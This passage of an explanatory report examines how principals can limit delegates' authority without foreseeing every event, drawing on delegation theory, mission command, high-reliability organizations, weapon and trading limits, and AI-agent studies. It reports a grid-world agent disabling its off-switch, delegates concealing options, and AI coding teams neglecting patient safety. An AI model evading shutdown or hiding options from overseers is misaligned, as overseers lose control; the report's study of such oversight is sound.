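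An unforeseen event is a more extreme version of the same mistake. Suppose a new disease breaks out and the right order becomes 3. The cap forces a loss of at least (3 − 0.9)², or 4.41. A free agent with a bias of 0.1 orders 3.1 and loses 0.01. A cap thus protects the managers against their ignorance of the agent, but harms them when they are ignorant about the world. The expected losses are:

| | Ordinary week | Outbreak |
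|---|---|---|
| Bias known to be 0.1, agent free | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Bias known to be 0.1, cap of 0.9 | 0.0087 | 4.41 |
| 10 percent chance of a bias of 5, agent free | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 10 percent chance of a bias of 5, cap of 0.9 | 0.032 | 4.41 |

If the managers are certain that the bias is 0.1, the cap saves them so little that they should drop it once the weekly chance of an outbreak exceeds about 1 in 3,300. If there is a 10 percent chance that the bias is 5, they should keep the cap unless the chance of an outbreak exceeds 57 percent. If the chance of an outbreak is 1 percent, the cap is worthwhile when the chance that the agent is badly biased exceeds about 1 in 580.

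These thresholds come from invented numbers and would change with a different outbreak or bias. But people who would limit authority often disagree with those who would extend it because they worry more about a bad delegate than about a situation the rules did not anticipate. To settle this by calculation, a principal would have to compare the probabilities of two rare things, which people have a poor record of estimating.

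The case for freedom in an outbreak also assumes that the agent's bias is still 0.1 when *t* is 3. The managers have watched the agent only in ordinary weeks, so they have little evidence about what it would do in an outbreak. A free agent does better than the cap in the outbreak only if its bias is below 2.1. If its bias jumped to 5, it would order 8,000 boxes and the loss would be 25. This objection is especially strong for AI agents, because their behavior in familiar conditions may be a poor guide to what they do in unfamiliar ones.

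*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what a principal should do without any probabilities for *t*. It judges each rule by the largest loss the rule could produce for any value of *t* between 0 and 1. If the bias is at most 0.5, the best fixed rule lets the delegate choose any action between 0 and 1. If the bias is larger, the principal should fix the action at 0.5. A tighter cap does not reduce the largest possible loss, because any fixed rule that lets the action respond to *t* exposes the principal to the full loss of *b*² for some value of *t*.

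A principal can do better by choosing the rule by lottery. With a bias of 0.5, the largest expected loss under the best fixed rule is 0.25. He and colleagues describe a lottery that reduces this to 0.1875 by fixing the action at 0.25 one time in three and otherwise letting the delegate choose between 0.5 and 1. The best possible lottery reduces it to about 0.166. But with a bias of 0.1, by their formula, even the best lottery improves on free choice by only about 0.01 percent. A principal who knows only that the delegate's bias is small therefore loses almost nothing by letting it choose freely.

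That guarantee still requires *t* to stay between 0 and 1, so it does not cover the outbreak. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, cite an earlier proof that full delegation is best when *t* has no upper bound. This is because, under any cap, a large enough *t* would make the loss arbitrarily large, while the loss from a free delegate with a constant bias never exceeds *b*². These results assume that the principal knows the bias. He and colleagues also consider a principal who knows only that the bias is below some maximum. The best rule then treats the delegate as though it had that maximum bias, so the principal's ignorance about the delegate is again a reason to give it less freedom.

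### Options and events that nobody listed

In the outbreak example, the managers did not think of the event. A principal may also fail to think of some actions a delegate could take. In *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, Auster and Pavoni (2024) find that a delegate can take advantage of this.

Suppose the mask agent knows every order size that suppliers will accept, but the managers know only those that the agent tells them about. If the managers knew every size, they would set the cap at 0.9. According to Auster and Pavoni's formula, the agent does best by concealing every size between about 0.82 and 0.98. The managers then permit 0.98, since no size they know is closer to 0.9. The agent loses the sizes it concealed but gains a higher maximum. Auster and Pavoni report a similar pattern in their earlier survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors.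 The less investors knew about finance, the fewer products their advisers offered them, and the more extreme those products seemed.

In this model the principal lists what the delegate may do, because a list of prohibitions would leave the delegate free to do anything the principal never thought of. Auster and Pavoni also consider a clause that lets the delegate propose an action outside the list once it has seen the situation, and they give conditions under which this always benefits the principal. But the clause gives the delegate less reason to disclose its options at the start. With such a clause, the hospital's agent could ask for 3,100 boxes during the outbreak, which would remove most of the harm the cap causes if somebody is available to answer in time.

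*Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021) examines a principal who is unaware of some events. The principal is an investor who hires a financial adviser. Here *t* measures how risky the economy is, again from 0 to 1. The investor always wants a somewhat more defensive portfolio than the adviser would choose. The investor has never considered some values of *t*, but the adviser knows they are possible.

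If the gap between their preferences is 0.1 and the investor believes that *t* must lie between 0.7 and 0.8, she thinks her best portfolio is 0.85. Lei and Zhao assume that she permits everything she considers harmless, so she forbids only the portfolios between 0.55 and 0.85 and expects the adviser to choose 0.85 every time. But if *t* is actually below 0.55, the adviser can do as he likes. By their formulas, he also does best to say nothing about the events she has missed. An investor who is aware of fewer events tends to delegate more, though this result depends on the assumption that she permits whatever seems harmless to her.

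Her ignorance adds little to her loss. If *t* is actually spread evenly from 0 to 1, her average loss is about 0.012, compared with 0.0087 if she had known of every event and set the best limit. If she had instead written "only 0.85", which she would have thought equivalent, her loss would have been 0.146. So a list of permitted actions, like the one in Auster and Pavoni's model, would have served her much worse here. Prohibitions left the adviser free to respond to events she had never imagined, and his preferences were close enough to hers that he used this freedom fairly well. An adviser with very different aims could have used the same freedom to do her great harm.

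### Trusting a delegate with every decision or only some

A principal who doubts the delegate's aims can also restrict the kinds of decision it makes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when a principal should be willing to leave an AI system every possible decision, and when it is enough to trust the system with a particular class of decisions. The analysis allows the principal to be uncertain about what the system believes and wants.

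Their main theorem sets a very demanding condition for trusting a delegate with every decision. After learning exactly what the delegate believes and wants, the principal must agree with the delegate on every choice between two actions, unless the principal is indifferent between them. The proof shows that a single disagreement rules out full delegation. Suppose that, once the managers learned what the mask agent was like, they would prefer supplier A while the agent would choose supplier B. Someone can then construct a decision in which the choice between A and B matters only if the agent is like that. The managers would lose by delegating that decision, so they should not delegate every decision.

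This argument depends on a very large set of possible decisions, including artificial ones like the one in the proof. Herrmann and colleagues state this assumption and others, including that the delegate is certain of its own beliefs and values. An actual job involves far fewer possible decisions, so the theorem is a weak objection to giving an agent one job, though a strong one to giving it unlimited authority.

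A bet on rain illustrates the difference. A ticket pays $1 if it rains, and nobody yet knows its price. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50 percent. The delegate will say either 60 or 40 percent, but the principal considers the delegate far too cautious and believes that rain is certain if it says 60 percent and impossible if it says 40 percent. If the price is below 40 cents, the delegate always buys, as the principal would have done. Above 60 cents, neither buys. Between those prices, the delegate buys exactly when it is going to rain, which is better than the principal could do alone. So the principal never loses by delegating this bet, even though they would still disagree in some cases. For example, if the price were 90 cents and the principal heard the delegate say 60 percent, she would want to buy, but the delegate would refuse.

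Even within a narrow class of decisions, better information may not make up for different aims. In another of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −$5, $3 or $8, each equally likely. She opens it every time and makes $2.00 on average. Before deciding whether to open it, Bob learns one amount that is not in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, he would make her $2.33 on average. But he values each outcome at either $4 more or $3 less than she does, with equal probability. His decisions would earn her only $1.92 on average, so she should keep the decision.

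Another example is less successful. The box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Alice would never open it. Bob can again rule out one amount, and he is more cautious than Alice about large sums. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should let him decide even if he charges $50. But the outcomes in their table average about −$2, and she would get zero by leaving the box closed. Without the fee she would gain about $23 on average, so the example still shows that a delegate with different aims can be useful, but not that Bob is worth $50.

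They also consider what they call reach, the decisions a delegate can get to. In their example, Alice can open any of three boxes and makes $0.67 on average. Bob has the same information and aims but can also open two better boxes, and he averages $1.90. Alice should therefore delegate to him, and would still gain if he charged her a dollar. But greater reach could equally lead a delegate to worse boxes. Alice needs some idea of which boxes each of them will come across, so delegating a class of decisions still requires a forecast.

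Limiting the kinds of decisions an agent can make can reduce that burden. If the hospital gives its agent access only to mask orders, the agent cannot damage the payroll, regardless of its goals or the circumstances. But an outbreak can still disrupt mask orders, and the managers must still decide how large an order the agent may place.

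## Do teams handle surprises better when they may decide for themselves?

The delegation model assumes that the delegate can see the situation and the principal cannot. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explained why this is often true. He was arguing against central planning of whole economies, but his reasoning applies to any large organization. Much of what people need to know to decide well concerns one place at one time, such as a machine standing idle or a ship about to sail half empty. Planners at the center work from statistics that lump together goods of different quality or location, although those differences may determine what is best to do. Hayek thought the main economic problem was adapting quickly to local changes, so the decisions should go to the "man on the spot".

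He also saw that the man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy, even though his decisions have to fit in with everyone else's. Hayek's answer was the price system. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people who use tin cut back without knowing why it has become scarce. Armies and hospitals don't have prices to guide their staff, so anyone who delegates there must find another way to tell people what the rest of the organization needs.

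### Mission command

Armies have tried to solve this problem through mission command, in which a commander states what the force should achieve and why, and subordinates decide how. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the practice to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that nobody could plan with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He therefore wanted commanders to give only the most essential orders and leave tactics to the officers who could see the field. He thought a commander who kept intervening would make his subordinates less effective and take on more work than he could finish.

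The US Army's 1905 regulations told officers to stress the object of an order and leave the means open if soldiers might have to carry it out in "circumstances which the originator of the order cannot completely forecast". Ulysses Grant had already written such an order in April 1864. He told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and do as much damage as he could to the enemy's resources, but declined to give him a plan of campaign. Grant did ask to see Sherman's own plan as early as possible, and Sherman sent it within a week.

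Mission command still limits what subordinates may decide. They must act within the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and the desired result. Commanders keep some decisions for themselves, and the rules of engagement and the law of war bind everyone. Control is tighter where units depend on one another's timing. In an air assault, for instance, commanders plan the flight and the landing precisely but leave more of the ground fighting open. Subordinates who have time should report a change in the situation before they act on it. Commanders remain responsible for whatever their subordinates do.

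A soldier who is unsure whether to contact the commander first or seize a fleeting chance should act, provided the action fits the commander's intent. This default is very different from the refusal that Bucci and Lu recommend for software, because doing nothing in the middle of a battle is rarely safe. The Army has also spent years preparing its people for such moments. It lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the principles of mission command, and wants subordinates to practice taking the initiative in training, where mistakes do little harm.

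The U.S. Army supports its case for mission command mainly with examples of success. In July 1943, high winds scattered American paratroopers far from their drop zones in Sicily. Small groups attacked whatever was nearby, cutting communications and blocking roads, and some German reports overestimated their numbers as much as tenfold. This is good evidence that soldiers who share a purpose can manage without new orders. But the manual includes no count of the times a subordinate's initiative went wrong, so it cannot establish how often mission command works. Many units may not practice it, either. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, the head of the Army's training command, admits that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere".

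### Companies in the 2008 crisis

Companies provide better evidence, because the 2008 financial crisis hit many of them at once. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) compared manufacturers that had given their plant managers wide authority before the crisis with those that had kept decisions at headquarters. They used a survey of firms in ten rich countries and a second survey, developed with the US Census Bureau, of American plants. The surveys covered, for example, how much a plant manager could invest without asking headquarters, and who decided on hiring and new products.

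In theory, the crisis could have favored either centralized or decentralized firms. Aghion and colleagues expected it to widen the gap between what headquarters and plant managers wanted, since a local manager may resist layoffs or closing a project. In the delegation model, this is an increase in the delegate's bias. But a crisis also increases uncertainty, which makes local knowledge more valuable.

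Local knowledge turned out to matter more. In the sectors that the crisis hit hardest, decentralized firms outperformed centralized ones and were more likely to survive. The researchers identified those sectors by how exports had changed and by how durable the products were, because buyers can put off replacing a durable product. They found further support when they measured turbulence by how quickly products came and went and by swings in the stock market. In an earlier version of the paper, Aghion and colleagues estimated that differences in decentralization accounted for about 15 percent of the differences in countries' economic growth after the crisis. But that estimate extrapolates from firms to whole economies, and the published article's abstract omits it.

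Firms choose how much to delegate, and those with able plant managers may delegate more, so the managers' ability could explain why decentralized firms did better. But able managers should help in every sector, and the advantage was concentrated in the hardest-hit ones, which is some reason to credit decentralization itself. Good managers may also matter more in a crisis, so the pattern is not proof. Aghion and colleagues considered two other explanations, managers' fear of bankruptcy and changes in the cost of coordination, and found that neither accounted for the result. They also warn that decentralization is the wrong choice in many environments.

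The study compares wider with narrower authority. A plant manager who may invest $500,000 without asking still has a limit, though a higher one than a manager who may invest $5,000. The results are therefore a reason to set generous limits before a crisis, but they provide little evidence about managers with no limits.

### Aircraft carriers, power grids and air traffic control

A plant manager may have weeks to respond to a fall in orders, but people in more dangerous work may have only seconds. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley began studying what they called high-reliability organizations, which had far fewer accidents than their work seemed to make likely. They interviewed and observed US air traffic controllers, staff at a Californian power company, and the crews of two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They found that in an emergency, authority moved to the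 people who knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier could call off a landing. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and a colleague later listed this deference to expertise among five hallmarks of such organizations.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that the researchers selected organizations for their good safety records. Organizations with many accidents may let authority move in the same way, and studying only the safe ones would not reveal this. The cases were also unusually predictable. La Porte and a co-author had themselves written that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Carrier landings had changed slowly over about 75 years, and in peacetime a crew could cancel flights in bad weather. Much of the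 evidence that frontline experts handle surprises well therefore comes from organizations that rarely faced them.

Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, answers that the choice of cases was deliberate. La Porte's group had noticed organizations that did better than expected and wanted to find out how they worked. The group did not set out to test a large sample or give recommendations. This is a reasonable defense of the research, but it leaves a principal without evidence that moving authority to the front line prevents accidents. The studies show only that some very safe organizations do it. Many others, especially hospitals, have since tried to copy them. Progress in hospitals has been slow, and Myers and Sutcliffe (2022) gave *High reliability organising in healthcare* the subtitle "still a long way left to go".

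Leveson and colleagues also point out that the sailor may only abort a landing, not order one. An aborted landing sends the aircraft back into nearly empty sky, so it is almost always safe, even if the sailor was mistaken. The Navy can therefore let everyone on deck abort a landing without foreseeing every reason for doing so.

This works less well where stopping creates another danger. At busy airports, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Neither the pilot nor the controller can see enough of the whole system to prevent this, so somebody has to change the procedures or the runways beforehand. Leveson and colleagues note that operators who ignored procedures have sometimes prevented accidents but have frequently caused them, and that usually nobody can tell beforehand which will happen. As Hayek recognized, people on the spot also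 need to know how their decisions will affect everything else.

### Teams of AI agents

Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations* that in high-risk uses, people and AI systems together must function as a high-reliability organization. But human teams have some advantages over AI agents. Soldiers and sailors train together, share norms with the people who command them, and can lose their careers or their freedom if they abuse their authority. AI agents are trained too, but the principal who deploys one has usually had no part in its training. If the agent causes harm, the law holds people or companies liable rather than the agent.

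Hayek's argument also changes for AI agents. An agent can easily send its principal a full record of what it observes, which a plant manager could never do, but the principal still lacks the time to read it. The case for letting the agent decide therefore depends more on speed than on knowledge that cannot be passed on to the principal.

Experiments have found that a team of agents can behave worse than its individual members. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at keeping to ethical standards. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why.

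In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Treating 27 and discharging the rest would have cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

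In some runs, one agent did the whole job, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight coders, who could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means it missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than about 5 for the two weakest models.

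In a second task, the agents had to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Someone who had tested a single agent, or even a team on another task, could not have predicted how a team would do on this one.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. The coders were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data. When they did find that it missed sepsis patients, they were less likely to fix it, and might treat the problem as someone else's. Every coder could run the program and edit the shared files, but the manager had assigned each of them only one part. The researchers point out that keeping to an assignment is often sensible, because an agent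 that goes beyond it can do harm too.

If this explanation is right, teams that did test the program, notice the harm and try to fix it should have done nearly as well as single agents. The researchers checked this with a regression across all five models. The figures are percentage points of sepsis cases caught:

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain remaining after adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing |
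|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The adjustment removes 84 percent of the single agent's advantage. Another AI model, which had been given each run's outcome, judged the agents' behavior from the transcripts. It had to support each judgment with a quotation, but the outcomes may still have influenced its judgments. On the news task, the same three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

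The manager made one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. Adding a safety lead was one of the most effective changes, though its results were uneven on two models. It worked most reliably when the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The document alone did not make agents test more, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it made them more cautious within their own parts of the program. The document resembles a statement of the commander's intent, and for these teams it was much more effective when someone also had the authority to pursue its aim.

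Several other remedies failed to close the gap reliably. The researchers required dedicated reviewers, fellow coders or the manager to approve each part, and in some runs told them to look for safety problems. They also tried requiring coders to report concerns to the manager, and telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole program and fix any safety problem they saw. That last instruction is the most similar to the rule on the carrier, where everyone may call off a landing, but calling off a landing is much simpler than repairing a program that eight agents have written.

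In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. With Opus 4.1, which had the clearest gap in these tests, appointing an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's.

All these agents ran on Anthropic's models, and their instructions included the conflict between safety and cost from the start. The experiments therefore tested whether a team acts on a problem that nobody owns, which is only part of handling an unforeseen event. Still, nobody can be assigned an unforeseen event in advance, so a team that keeps strictly to its assignments is likely to neglect it. Appointing a lead reduces that risk by giving one agent much wider authority than the others. But a lead that may change any file could also break one, so the principal has to decide what limits to place on it.

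## Can a limit be set without foreseeing what it must guard against?

A principal can set a limit without knowing what will go wrong, but needs to know something about the work, and how much depends on the kind of limit. Governments and humanitarian groups have closely examined possible limits on autonomous weapons, because even the person who launches one does not know exactly what it will attack.

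### Limits on weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that something in the weapon's surroundings triggers the attack, so the user does not choose the particular target, time or place. To make up for some of this unpredictability, the report recommends restricting the type of target, the area, the duration and the weapon's effects.

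In 2021, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommended new international rules along these lines, and ICRC (2026) calls for an international agreement with much the same list. A draft from a UN expert group, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would also limit how many attacks a weapon may make by itself and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human involvement. None of this is binding yet. Talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two years proposing rules, which could still be optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

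A limit on permitted tasks requires the most detailed knowledge. Existing autonomous weapons mainly protect ships, bases or territory from incoming missiles and shells. To limit a weapon to such targets, a designer has to describe them in terms a sensor can measure, such as heat, weight or speed. This works fairly well for missiles, because few civilian objects move like one. It works badly for people, because the law protects soldiers from the moment they surrender, and surrendering doesn't change their heat or weight.

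To limit the area, the user must know who is there and be able to keep others out. Navies can declare an exclusion zone at sea, and an army can put up fences and warning signs on land, but neither measure works well in a town.

The reason to limit how long a weapon stays active is that its surroundings change while it waits. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) uses landmines, an extreme example, to distinguish two meanings of "predictable". A mine stays where soldiers put it and explodes once, when something above a certain weight presses on it. Its mechanism is very predictable, but its consequences are not, because nobody knows who will step on it or when. A timer that disarmed each mine after a few weeks could prevent much of the harm. The army setting it would have to estimate how long the fighting will last, but wouldn't need to predict who will walk there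 afterwards.

Limiting the number of munitions a weapon carries puts an aggregate limit on the damage it can do. A launcher that carries four missiles cannot fire a fifth, whatever goes wrong with its software. Its designer needs to know how much damage one missile can do, but not which fault might launch it. This limit is unusually hard to evade because it restricts the weapon's capability as well as its authority.

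The ICRC doesn't treat these restrictions as a substitute for prediction. It would ban any autonomous weapon whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and would apply limits only to the rest. One legal reason for caution, according to Boulanin and colleagues, is that the user of a weapon must be reasonably certain of its effects in each attack. A company that can afford to lose the full amount of its spending cap has no such duty. Limits can make up for poor forecasting much more when the principal only has to limit a loss than when it must justify each harm in advance.

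### Size, total and rate

Stock trading has a version of the payments cap from the start of this report. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010 requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks reject orders that are out of range in price or size, look like duplicates, or would take a customer past a total credit limit. A broker can reject a bad order without knowing whether a typing mistake, a faulty program or a fraud produced it. But the broker needs to know what an ordinary order looks like, because the rule specifies which quantities to check but lets the broker set the limits.

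A limit is easier to set for a total than for a single action. Suppose the company with the payments agent normally pays $300,000 a month in 1,000 payments. The payments vary independently, and they typically differ from the $300 average by about $300. The monthly total will typically differ from its average by only about 3 percent, because large and small payments largely offset each other. The company could set a monthly cap of $330,000 and rarely reach it in ordinary business. If a fault misdirected every payment, the cap would limit the month's loss to $330,000, whatever caused the fault.

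A daily cap would stop the fault sooner, but a day's total is harder to predict. With about 33 payments a day, the total typically differs from its $10,000 average by about 17 percent, so a cap with the same margin for ordinary variation would be about $15,000. If someone noticed the fault after two days, the company would have lost at most $30,000. Real payments bunch around paydays and the end of the year, so a company should set its cap from its own records instead of this formula.

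Hospitals limit the rate of doses as well as their size when they give patients a morphine pump. Each press of the button delivers a small dose, often 1 milligram, and the pump then locks the button for several minutes. Whoever sets the lock has to know how quickly morphine takes effect, so that patients can feel one dose before they ask for another. Rate limits in other fields also work by giving someone time to notice a problem, so they only postpone the harm if nobody is watching.

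### Stopping, undoing and expiring

A trigger can stop all activity once a measurement passes a threshold. US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent, unless the market is about to close. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Regulators approved these thresholds in 2012, and they halted trading four times in March 2020 as Covid-19 spread. The regulators could set them without foreseeing a pandemic, but they needed a measurement that would reflect almost any serious shock and had to judge that a pause would do less harm than continued trading.

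An aircraft cannot pause in flight, so the trigger has to start a maneuver. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, performs the maneuver and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

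The F-16's ground-collision system does not need to detect why the aircraft is about to crash, so it also works when the pilot is disoriented or distracted. Engineers use the same arrangement, called run-time assurance, when a complicated controller is too hard to test fully. A simple, separate monitor switches to a thoroughly tested backup controller when the system reaches a set boundary. Engineers still have to know where the boundary lies and place it where the backup can still recover. The F-16 system needs an accurate map and a good model of how the aircraft flies. It does not prevent collisions with other aircraft, because it measures only the distance to the ground.

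A reversibility requirement restricts a delegate to actions that somebody can undo. For example, programmers often let an AI agent edit a separate copy of their code, which they can discard, but not the version that customers are using. The principal can set this limit without listing the mistakes the agent might make, but must know that discarding the copy removes every effect. It does not if the agent can also send emails or publish a password while it works.

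An expiry date ends a permission unless someone renews it. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, which used to last up to 398 days. In 2025, browser makers and the companies that issue certificates voted to reduce the maximum in stages to 47 days by 2029. One reason was that the facts behind a certificate go out of date, and browsers do not reliably learn when an issuer has cancelled one. To set the limit, they had to judge how long the facts usually stay true, but they did not have to predict which certificates would go bad or why.

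A permission can also expire when the evidence supporting it no longer applies. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that its owners tested only in fairly calm markets. When the market becomes turbulent, the tests no longer support the agent's authority, so the system limits the agent to smaller trades, trades that a person approves, or recommendations alone. The system also rejects any order that it approved before the change but has not yet sent. Shajari tested this method with a simulated broker. The method responds faster than a fixed expiry date would, but someone must first identify which conditions the tests depended on, whereas a fixed date also covers changes that nobody thought to monitor.

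### Limits written for AI agents

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) combines several kinds of limit into a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that a principal has approved in advance. An action is inside the envelope if it fits the task, rests on acceptable evidence, uses a permitted method and falls within the agent's authority. The agent acts when an action is inside the envelope, asks when it is at the boundary, and refuses or passes the decision to someone with more authority when it is outside.

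In one example, an agent must change an employee's flight because a meeting has moved. It may hold a seat and draft a message on its own if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It must use seat and price data less than 15 minutes old. It must ask first if the increase is close to the cap, and it needs approval to buy a ticket or change an international trip.

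Many surprises would put an action outside this envelope, so the agent would have to consult someone even though nobody had listed the event. But an action can still meet every condition after an unforeseen event. If the meeting moved because a hurricane was approaching, a cheap domestic flight into the storm would meet them all. Armesto and Kolb present a framework and a plan for testing it, but no experimental results.

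They also describe a version for cases where the agent cannot be sure that an action meets the conditions. The agent may act only if the probability that the action meets them is above a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. To see why it should rise, suppose that answering a question takes $5 of an employee's time. If a mistake would cost $50, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 10. If a mistake would cost $1,000, it should ask whenever the chance exceeds 1 in 200.

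This rule brings back the forecasting that a simple cap avoids, because someone must rate the severity of each action and the agent must estimate its own chance of error. Dykstra (2026) warns in *Accountable partial understanding* that current AI systems sound equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds, and that their stated confidence is only weakly related to their reliability. If an agent is wrongly 99.9 percent sure, it will pass even the strictest threshold in this example, while a $200 cap would still apply.

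Attainable utility preservation takes a different approach, by making an agent pay for side effects that nobody has listed. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent its real goal and a set of other, auxiliary goals, which can be random. The agent scores each possible action as follows:

score = *R* − λ × (|*Q*₁(act) − *Q*₁(wait)| + |*Q*₂(act) − *Q*₂(wait)| + …) / (*Q*₁(wait) + *Q*₂(wait) + …)

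Here *R* is the ordinary reward for the action. *Q*₁(act) is how well the agent could pursue the first auxiliary goal after acting, and *Q*₁(wait) is how well it could pursue that goal after doing nothing for one step. The score is the reward minus a penalty for changing what the agent could achieve later, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the robot waits. A short route earns a reward of 1 but breaks some equipment, which changes the three values to 4, 10 and 7. The changes total 9, which is 0.3 of the original 30. If the penalty's weight, λ, is 0.67, the default Turner and colleagues used, the short route scores 1 − 0.67 × 0.3, or about 0.80. A longer route earns only 0.9 but changes just one value, by 1, so it scores about 0.88. The robot takes the longer route, although nobody told it that the equipment mattered.

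Different goals often depend on the same things, and the method relies on this. Broken equipment gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent could, for example, push a crate irretrievably into a corner. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects. Turner later reported in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the method scales to complex environments.

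The penalty counts gains in the agent's ability as well as losses. If someone is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch would make the agent better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

But in one of the grid worlds, the simplest version of the agent disabled its off-switch. The formula compares acting now with waiting one step, and after waiting, the agent could still have disabled the switch, so disabling it now seemed to change very little. Under the paper's formulas and experimental settings, the penalty for disabling the switch would be 1, while a comparison with actually being shut down would give 250. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing what happens over several steps, but then the agent needs a model that can predict those steps.

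### Where foresight is still needed

The off-switch result supports the objection that setting any limit requires a forecast. Someone has to choose which quantity to restrict, and harm can come from one left unrestricted. The F-16 system measures only the distance to the ground, and a landmine is restricted in every way except time. Attackers make this harder because, as Dykstra points out, they need to find only one gap. Dykstra recommends keeping a register of what people still do not understand about a system. This will not reveal an event that nobody has imagined, but it can keep a principal from assuming that a spending cap also protects the customer list.

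The choice can also become outdated when a delegate gains new abilities. Armesto and Kolb prove that adding conditions to an envelope can never permit an action it previously excluded, but their proof assumes that the set of possible actions stays the same. If the travel agent gains access to the company's payroll, someone has to review the whole envelope.

Setting the number for a limit also requires a forecast, and the number can go out of date even if the limit applies to the right quantity. When US exchanges introduced trading halts in 1988, they set the first threshold at a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, which was then about 12 percent. By 1997 the market had risen so far that a fall of about 7 percent closed it early, even though the exchanges had raised the thresholds. Regulators switched to percentages the next year. In attainable utility preservation, the number is λ.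 In the grid worlds, the agent never completed its task by reaching the goal if λ was above 1, and side effects returned when λ was too small. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering λ until the agent becomes useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a way to adjust a similar number automatically, raising it after each observed failure.

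A default that is safe in every situation is often harder to find. The ICRC notes that an emergency stop suits a factory robot but could cause a crash if a self-driving car used it on a busy highway. Boulanin and colleagues mention three defaults for a weapon that leaves its permitted area: stopping, destroying itself or returning to a set place. Self-destruction that is harmless over the sea might kill people over a town. An enemy may also be able to trigger the default, for example by jamming the radio link.

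Even "do nothing" is hard to define. An agent that must keep the world as it was at the start may be penalized when the hands of a clock move. If the comparison is instead with a world in which the agent had never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the trash might collect the reward and then throw the vase away, since the vase would have been lost without the robot. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with waiting at that step, the choice that let the agent disable its off-switch.

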